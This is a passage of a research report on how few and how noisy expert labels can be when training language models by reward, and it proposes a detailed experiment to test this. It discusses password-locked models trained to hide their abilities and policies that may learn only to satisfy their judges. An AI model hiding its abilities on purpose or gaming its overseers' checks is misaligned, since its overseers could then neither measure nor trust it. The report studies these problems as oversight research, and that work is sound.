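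Ye and Benton tested selection only on prompted proxies and judged it by how well the proxies agreed with the expert, so careful selection might still help a fine-tuned proxy. Asghari and colleagues' method chooses what to compare, but its tenfold saving also includes the benefit of updating the proxy continuously.

### One proof check for eight answers

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems without an answer key. They checked only the most common answer in each group of eight answers. For each check, one language model translated the problem and the proposed answer into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A second model checked the translation, and a third tried up to 16 times to prove the answer correct. If the third model succeeded, every matching answer earned a reward.

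If the proof failed, the method slightly penalized the most common answer and scored each of the other answers by how common it was among them. The table compares this with simpler ways of handling a failed proof, using average scores across nine tests of mathematics, programming and general ability.

| What happens when no proof succeeds | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
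| Reward the most common answer anyway | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| Reward a randomly chosen answer | 30.1 | 27.8 | 37.0 |
| Give no reward | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Penalize the most common answer and score the rest | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| (Correct answer key, no proofs needed) | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

On every model, the full method came within half a point of training with the answer key. Giving no reward for doubtful answers was the next best choice or close to it. It was again safer than rewarding an unproved majority answer, which seriously harmed both Qwen models.

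About 15% of the answers the checker accepted were wrong, mainly because of faulty translations, and it rejected 12% of the correct ones. The system also stored the checker's verdicts, so a mistaken proof could reward the same wrong answer each time that answer won the vote. Training tolerated these errors, perhaps because the policy could not easily produce more of them. Gupta and Joshi describe a related experiment with a much weaker checker, in which only 25% to 39% of the accepted answers were right. Weighting votes by its verdicts improved on plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but discarding every answer it rejected made results worse.

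Most of the ability in this experiment came from the policy, which had to generate a correct answer before the checker could confirm it. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of groups with a proved answer rose from 53% to 71% during training. When a group's most common answer was wrong, the group contained no correct answer about four times in five, so also checking the second and third most common answers hardly helped.

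Making one check per group instead of scoring all eight answers still requires up to 45,000 checks over six passes through 7,500 problems. A computer can do that many, but an expert who spent an hour on each would need more than 22 years of full-time work.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Mallen and Belrose (2024) had already compared cheap and expensive labels on simpler tasks in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They trained Llama-3 8B to classify answers as right or wrong, first on labels from a much smaller model and then on correct labels. They assumed that a label from the smaller model cost $0.10 and a correct label cost $1. The table shows the best mix they found at each budget.

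| Budget | Share of labels that were cheap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

On a small budget, it was better to buy cheap labels because most of them were right. Once the model had learned what it could from them, correct labels improved it more. Buying correct labels for the questions the model was least sure about raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at the $257 budget and made no difference at the other budgets.

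Larger models needed fewer labels. On a set of exam questions, even 1,024 correct labels didn't reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, but 256 brought out most of what Llama-3 70B knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten labels, though Mallen and Belrose caution that OpenAI's earlier training may have made this test unusually easy for it. The result still supports the view that a few labels can be enough when a model already has the knowledge. But these models only had to recognize a right answer to a familiar kind of question, which is much easier than writing a good research plan.

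*LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) later compared labels from people with labels from a language model. Classifiers trained on 1,497 human labels had F1 scores 2.9 to 3.3 points higher than those trained on the same number of model labels. F1 combines the share of relevant tweets a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are correct. With 7.6 times as many model labels, which cost less than $0.70, the gap shrank to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. Many developers would accept the lower score at that price.

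Experts can also supply partial labels. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, by Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, considers problems that span several fields, so no single expert can confirm the whole answer. For example, a heart specialist may be unable to name a patient's illness but can still rule out heart disease.

Suppose each question has four options and experts rule out one of the three wrong ones at random. A wrong answer then matches the ruled-out option a third of the time, and a right answer never does. If 10% of a model's answers match, about 30% are wrong, so its accuracy is about 70%. Measuring accuracy this way takes nearly four times as many labels as full verdicts for the same precision, but experts who couldn't give a full verdict can still supply them. Yin and colleagues used such estimates to improve systems that search for better AI agent designs,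 not to score individual rollouts.

### Learning from easy cases

A developer might try to avoid expert labels on the hard task by training the model on easy cases that anyone can judge, hoping it will apply the same standard to hard ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) stress-tested this approach, along with methods that use no labels, in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

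The researchers used Llama models to judge whether statements were true. The easy-to-hard method used a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. The researchers trained it on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to harder material, such as solutions to grade-school math problems. Both kinds of method do well on ordinary versions of those problems, so they added complications that real uses would probably involve.

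In some tests, another feature of the text stood out more than its truth. On political claims, most methods detected whether a claim leaned left or right better than whether it was true, even though the instructions were about truth. In other tests, nearly all the unlabelled examples were of one kind, such as safe sequences of computer commands when the goal was to catch the rare malicious one. This often worsened the results of methods that learned from those examples. Canavan and colleagues also mixed in political opinions, which have no correct answer, and many methods were at least as confident about them as about mathematics.

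Combining labelled easy cases with unlabelled hard ones sometimes helped, as did combining the scores of several probes. No method was reliable across all the tests. Canavan and colleagues didn't fine-tune any models or use reinforcement learning, so a policy might generalize from easy cases better than their probes did. But if a developer used such a probe as a proxy reward, training could reinforce whichever feature the probe had learned to detect.

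Such failures could also go unnoticed. Developers would rely on easy cases when they had no trusted labels for hard ones, and without those labels they couldn't tell a probe that detects truth from one that detects political leaning. They would still need some expert judgments on the hard task to test the method, even if they trained on none of them.

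## Experiments that could settle the question

Optimists and sceptics about scarce oversight make different predictions. To decide between them, researchers would have to vary the number of expert labels and the errors in those labels in the same experiment, on tasks ranging from easy to too hard for the model to solve. Rahman and colleagues varied the two separately and left out problems their models never solved. Ye and Benton limited expert labels, but their tasks had no exact check to show when the expert was wrong. The design below is this report's own proposal, except for the parts credited to particular studies.

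### The closest experiment so far

*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared correct, random and format rewards on tasks that were easy or hard for the models. It also tested for leaked questions. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in percent. The last two tests come from KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning problems that depend little on prior knowledge.

| Test | Before training | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Format rewards | Questions completed word for word from the first 60% |
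|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 55.3 | 21.2 |
| Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 37.2 | 0 |
| Puzzle | 0.8 | 16.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

Random rewards nearly doubled the score on Operation, where the model showed no sign of having seen the questions. This is further evidence that leaked questions can't fully explain such gains. On Puzzle, which the model could hardly do, only correct rewards helped. But those runs used a correct reward for every answer, so they don't show how few labels would have been enough.

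### Tasks with a hidden check

Each task in the proposed study needs a program that checks answers exactly. A simulated expert uses the program to give verdicts and adds errors at a known rate. The policy learns only from the expert's verdicts, but the researchers know whether every output is correct, including those the expert never judges.

Several existing suites can generate such tasks. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 generators with matching checkers, in areas such as algebra, logic and graph theory. *RLVE* (2025) gives each generator a numbered difficulty level. In its sorting task, for example, a higher level means a longer list. *TRON* (2026) offers 520 generators of visual problems.

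A newly generated question can't have leaked into the model's training data, but the model may have practised the same kind of puzzle. For the hardest tasks, researchers should therefore invent new rules after the training data's cutoff date, much as Sun and colleagues invented a language for their factory puzzles.

The study would use four difficulty settings, in which the untrained model succeeds in 50%, 5%, 0.5% or none of 1,000 attempts at each problem. A single problem with no successes in 1,000 attempts could still have a success rate of 0.3%. If 200 such problems each have no successes, their average success rate is almost certainly below 0.0015%. Researchers should confirm each setting with fresh attempts, because some problems will by chance look harder or easier than they are. They should also repeat the study with at least three model families, since nearly all earlier training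 studies used Qwen.

### Crossing the number of labels with their errors

In the first part of the study, the policy trains only on outputs that the expert has judged. It receives 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 verdicts, each on a single attempt, and the expert errs on 0%, 20% or 40% of them. Each question comes up at least five times during training, and the errors take one of three forms:

- Redrawn errors occur independently each time the expert gives a verdict.
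- Persistent errors recur whenever the same question comes up.
- Errors tied to the model's own mistakes favour the wrong answers it gives most often.

An error-free condition brings the number of error conditions to seven, and testing each with three different numbers of labels gives 21 combinations. The researchers should set the error rates so that J starts at the same value for all three forms, then measure J again at the end.

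Under the 1/J² rule, 10,000 verdicts with 40% redrawn errors are equivalent to about 400 perfect ones when the policy succeeds half the time, so they should train a worse policy than 1,000 perfect verdicts would. If the two policies turn out equally good, reward training tolerates noise better than the rule predicts. Persistent errors should do more damage than redrawn ones at the same J.

### Ways to use 1,000 labels

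The second part compares seven ways of training, or arms. In all but the fine-tuning arm, the policy produces 100,000 outputs.

- **Full labels:** The expert judges every output.
- **Skipping:** The expert judges 1,000 outputs, and training ignores the rest.
- **Random fill:** The expert judges 1,000 outputs, and coin flips score the rest.
- **Trained proxy:** The researchers train a proxy on the expert's 1,000 verdicts, and the proxy scores the rest.
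- **Random rewards:** Coin flips score every output.
- **Format rewards:** Every answer in the required format earns a reward.
- **Fine-tuning:** The model learns to imitate the attempts that the expert approved among the 1,000.

If the expert judges whole groups of eight, 1,000 verdicts cover 125 groups. The table shows how many groups would contain both right and wrong answers if the success rate stayed at its starting level.

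| Starting success rate | Useful groups from 1,000 verdicts | Useful groups from 100,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 124 | about 12,400 |
| 5% | 42 | about 4,200 |
| 0.5% | 5 | about 490 |
| None in 1,000 attempts | almost certainly 0 | at most 1 or 2 |

In the fine-tuning arm, the expert would approve about 500, 50, 5 and 0 attempts at the four settings. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced itself. The model's own approved attempts are unlikely to do that. A useful variation would have the expert spend the same number of hours writing solutions instead of reviewing attempts.

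Some of the improvement in every arm may need no expert at all. To exclude it, researchers can compare each arm with the random or format arm, whichever scores higher:

share of gain recovered = (arm − better label-free arm) / (full labels − better label-free arm)

This measure is useful only if full labels clearly beat both label-free arms. On tasks with no successes in 1,000 attempts, all seven arms will probably fail. We include those tasks mainly to check the design, because a large gain from 1,000 verdicts would suggest that the tasks were easier than they seemed.

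### A suppressed ability and a missing one

Two models can both succeed on 0.5% of attempts for different reasons. One may have the ability but seldom use it, while the other may lack it and occasionally succeed by luck. To test whether training elicits an existing ability or teaches a new one, researchers need a pair of models that start at the same success rate but differ in this way.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid models' abilities by fine-tuning the models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Training on rewards often worked too, but only if the weaker model was good enough that a model imitating it sometimes answered correctly.

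The proposed study would start with two copies of one model. The researchers would teach one copy an invented skill, then train it to imitate poor attempts unless a password appears. The other copy would train on the same poor attempts but never learn the skill. Inventing the skill would let the researchers control exactly what each copy had learned, and *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* used invented biographies for a similar reason. Once both copies succeeded equally often without the password, each would train on 1,000 verdicts.

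Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, made this kind of comparison using supervised training instead of rewards. Some of their chess models had learned to respond to check and then lost the skill, while others had never trained on the responses. When both groups started from the same probability of a legal move, the never-trained models needed 5 to 20 times as much data to reach the target.

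Even those models had already learned something relevant. In positions with at least two legal replies, a never-trained model's top-ranked legal reply was the move actually played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance. Marosi and Antal therefore added a control in which they scrambled the labels of the correct moves. Models starting from scratch learned the real and scrambled rules equally fast, but the never-trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn the scrambled one. The proposed study could train a third copy on a scrambled version of the invented skill, which would show how much the never-taught copy had picked up from related material.

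The suppressed copy may make elicitation look easier than it usually is. In a small test by Greenblatt and colleagues, models whose abilities had been hidden from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later by fine-tuning.

For the fine-tuning arm, researchers could also measure how much a model learns from its labels. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define this amount as

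excess description length = sum over labels of (loss when the label first appears − final loss on new examples)

The loss is the number of bits needed to encode a label using the model's predictions. If 1,000 labels take an average of 0.60 bits each to encode when they first appear, and labels for new examples take an average of 0.45 bits after training, the model has absorbed about 150 bits. With random labels, the number of bits absorbed is near zero, because they contain no pattern that helps with new examples. If elicitation takes little information, the suppressed copy should reach a given score after absorbing fewer bits than the never-taught copy.

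### What each view predicts

The table gives predictions for tasks with a 5% starting success rate. Its percentages are shares of the gain recovered unless labeled otherwise. The thresholds are part of this proposal, and the researchers discussed earlier haven't committed to them.

| Condition | Optimists expect | Sceptics expect | Evidence against optimists | Evidence against sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
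| Full labels, 20% errors tied to the model's mistakes | Over 80% | Far less than with redrawn errors | Under 50% | The same result as with redrawn errors |
| Skipping | Over 80% | Under 30% | Under 50% | Over 80% |
| Random fill | About the same as skipping | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, while skipping works | About the same as skipping |
| Trained proxy | Over 80%, lasting to the end | An early rise, then a fall | Under 50% at the end | Over 80% at the end |
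| Random and format rewards | Some improvement in raw score | Little improvement in raw score | No improvement, even on the 50% tasks | Nearly as much improvement as with full labels |
| Fine-tuning on the same labels | Less than skipping | At least as much as skipping | Clearly more than skipping | Far less than skipping |
| Skipping, with a suppressed and a never-taught copy | The suppressed ability returns | Only the suppressed ability returns | Neither ability returns | Both copies improve equally |

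The random-fill arm, which replaces missing expert verdicts with coin flips, most directly tests whether tolerance of wrong judgments extends to missing ones. By the earlier formula, 1,000 expert verdicts mixed with 99,000 coin flips are worth about ten perfect verdicts at a 50% success rate and about two at 5%. A careful optimist about sparse oversight might expect this arm to fail too, but would then need an argument that doesn't rely on noise tolerance.

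If skipping fails and the trained proxy succeeds, a few expert labels are enough, but the success is explained by how well the proxy generalizes. If skipping works when the model starts with a 50% success rate but fails when it starts at 0.5%, optimists are right about tasks the model can already do and wrong about harder ones.

### How many problems and runs

Plesner and colleagues used a test of 90 problems, so one percentage point is less than one problem. Suppose two policies each try every problem once, and on 10% of the problems one succeeds and the other fails. The standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.10/90), or 3.3 points, so the 95% margin is about ±6.5 points. Averaging over several runs reduces the error from luck on individual attempts, but the result still depends on which 90 problems the researchers chose.

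To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly

number of problems = 7.85 × d / δ²

Here d is the share of problems on which only one policy succeeds, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution.

| Difference to detect | Problems needed if d is 10% | Problems needed if d is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,850 | 15,700 |
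| 3 points | about 870 | about 1,740 |
| 5 points | about 310 | about 630 |

A test of 2,000 problems per difficulty setting would therefore be large enough to resolve three points if training runs with the same settings always gave the same result. They don't. When Plesner and colleagues repeated their runs of Qwen3 8B, final scores had a standard deviation of 1.3 points with correct rewards and 1.9 points with 10% of groups inverted. With a value of 1.5, eight runs per arm, 2,000 problems and a d of 10%, the standard error in points is

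√(2 × 1.5²/8 + 0.10 × 100²/2,000) = √(0.56 + 0.50) ≈ 1.03

The study could then detect a difference of about 2.9 points. This estimate is somewhat high because part of the variation between runs came from the small test.

Each run by Plesner and colleagues took about 64 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip. At that rate, seven arms at four difficulty settings, with three model families and eight runs each, would take 672 runs and about 43,000 chip-hours. Testing the 21 label-and-error combinations on one model at two difficulty settings, with three runs each, would add about 8,000 chip-hours. A team with less computing power could start with the seven arms on the 5% tasks, which would take about 11,000 chip-hours.

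### What to report

Gupta and Joshi recommend a reporting standard that covers much of what this study needs. Under it, researchers measure false positives and false negatives separately on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training. They report the true reward beside the training reward, the final checkpoint as well as the best one, and pass@k as well as pass@1. They also test several model families, include random and format rewards for comparison, check for leaked questions, and use tests newer than the model's training data.

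Gupta and Joshi wrote their standard for automatic judges, so a study of scarce experts should also report how much expert work each method used. The total should include verdicts used to choose settings or decide when to stop. A method that trains on 500 verdicts and uses another 3,000 to pick the best checkpoint has used 3,500. Researchers should also report how long each verdict took and what they did with the outputs that no expert judged.

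Experimenters should register the predictions, the main comparison and the stopping rule before training begins. Otherwise, with seven arms and several difficulty settings, they could easily find a comparison to support either view.

### Measuring the expert's own errors

A simulated expert makes only the errors that researchers give it. To learn which errors human experts make, researchers could ask them to judge outputs on tasks whose answers can be checked exactly, without showing them the answers. Comparing the experts' verdicts with the exact check would give their false positive and false negative rates. The outputs should come from both early and late in training, since later mistakes may be more convincing.

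Having each expert judge some outputs twice, several weeks apart, would help separate random errors from persistent ones. Suppose an expert is wrong on 20% of outputs. If all the errors were independent, the two verdicts would differ on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%, of outputs. If they differ on only 8%, most of the errors recur. About four fifths of the errors are then persistent, under a simple model in which the expert always misjudges some outputs and errs at random on the rest. Having a second expert judge the same outputs would show which errors the two share.

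If a task has no exact check, researchers can plant flaws in good outputs and count how many the experts miss. Researchers could follow the example of Greenblatt and colleagues, who had GPT-4 introduce mistakes into its own correct programs and explain each one, producing a data set of 3,726 examples. Planted flaws may be easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes, so this method probably gives a lower limit on the experts' error rate. A panel with much more time per output could look for flaws that nobody planted, though it might share the experts' blind spots.

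### From exact checks to research plans

The number of labels that is enough for a logic puzzle probably won't be right for a research plan. But in both cases, the share of the gain recovered might depend in the same way on quantities that researchers can measure beforehand, such as the starting success rate, the expert's error rates and the share of those errors that recur. Researchers could estimate this relationship on the tasks with exact checks, measure the same quantities for research plans, and publish a prediction before training on the plans.

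*When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* gives conditions under which adding cheap proxy judgments provably reduces the expert data a model needs. These conditions could narrow the prediction, and researchers could check how closely a proxy meets them before relying on it. The study could also include partial labels like those Yin and colleagues use, in case experts can rule out a bad plan but not confirm a good one.

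The best tasks to try next are those where experts judge the work before they learn the correct answer. They can judge a plan for an inexpensive experiment before anyone runs it, or review code for security holes that researchers planted. Training would use only the experts' judgments. Researchers would later use the experimental results or the list of planted holes to check whether the policy had improved or had only learned to satisfy the experts.

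For tasks whose outcomes nobody can observe, the final test would have to rely on experts who took no part in the training. They could compare outputs from two policies without knowing which policy wrote which. With 500 independent comparisons, the margin of error on one policy's win rate is about 4.4 percentage points. At an hour each, those comparisons would take one expert about three months of full-time work. They would not reveal any errors in judgment that the new experts share with the experts who took part in the training.
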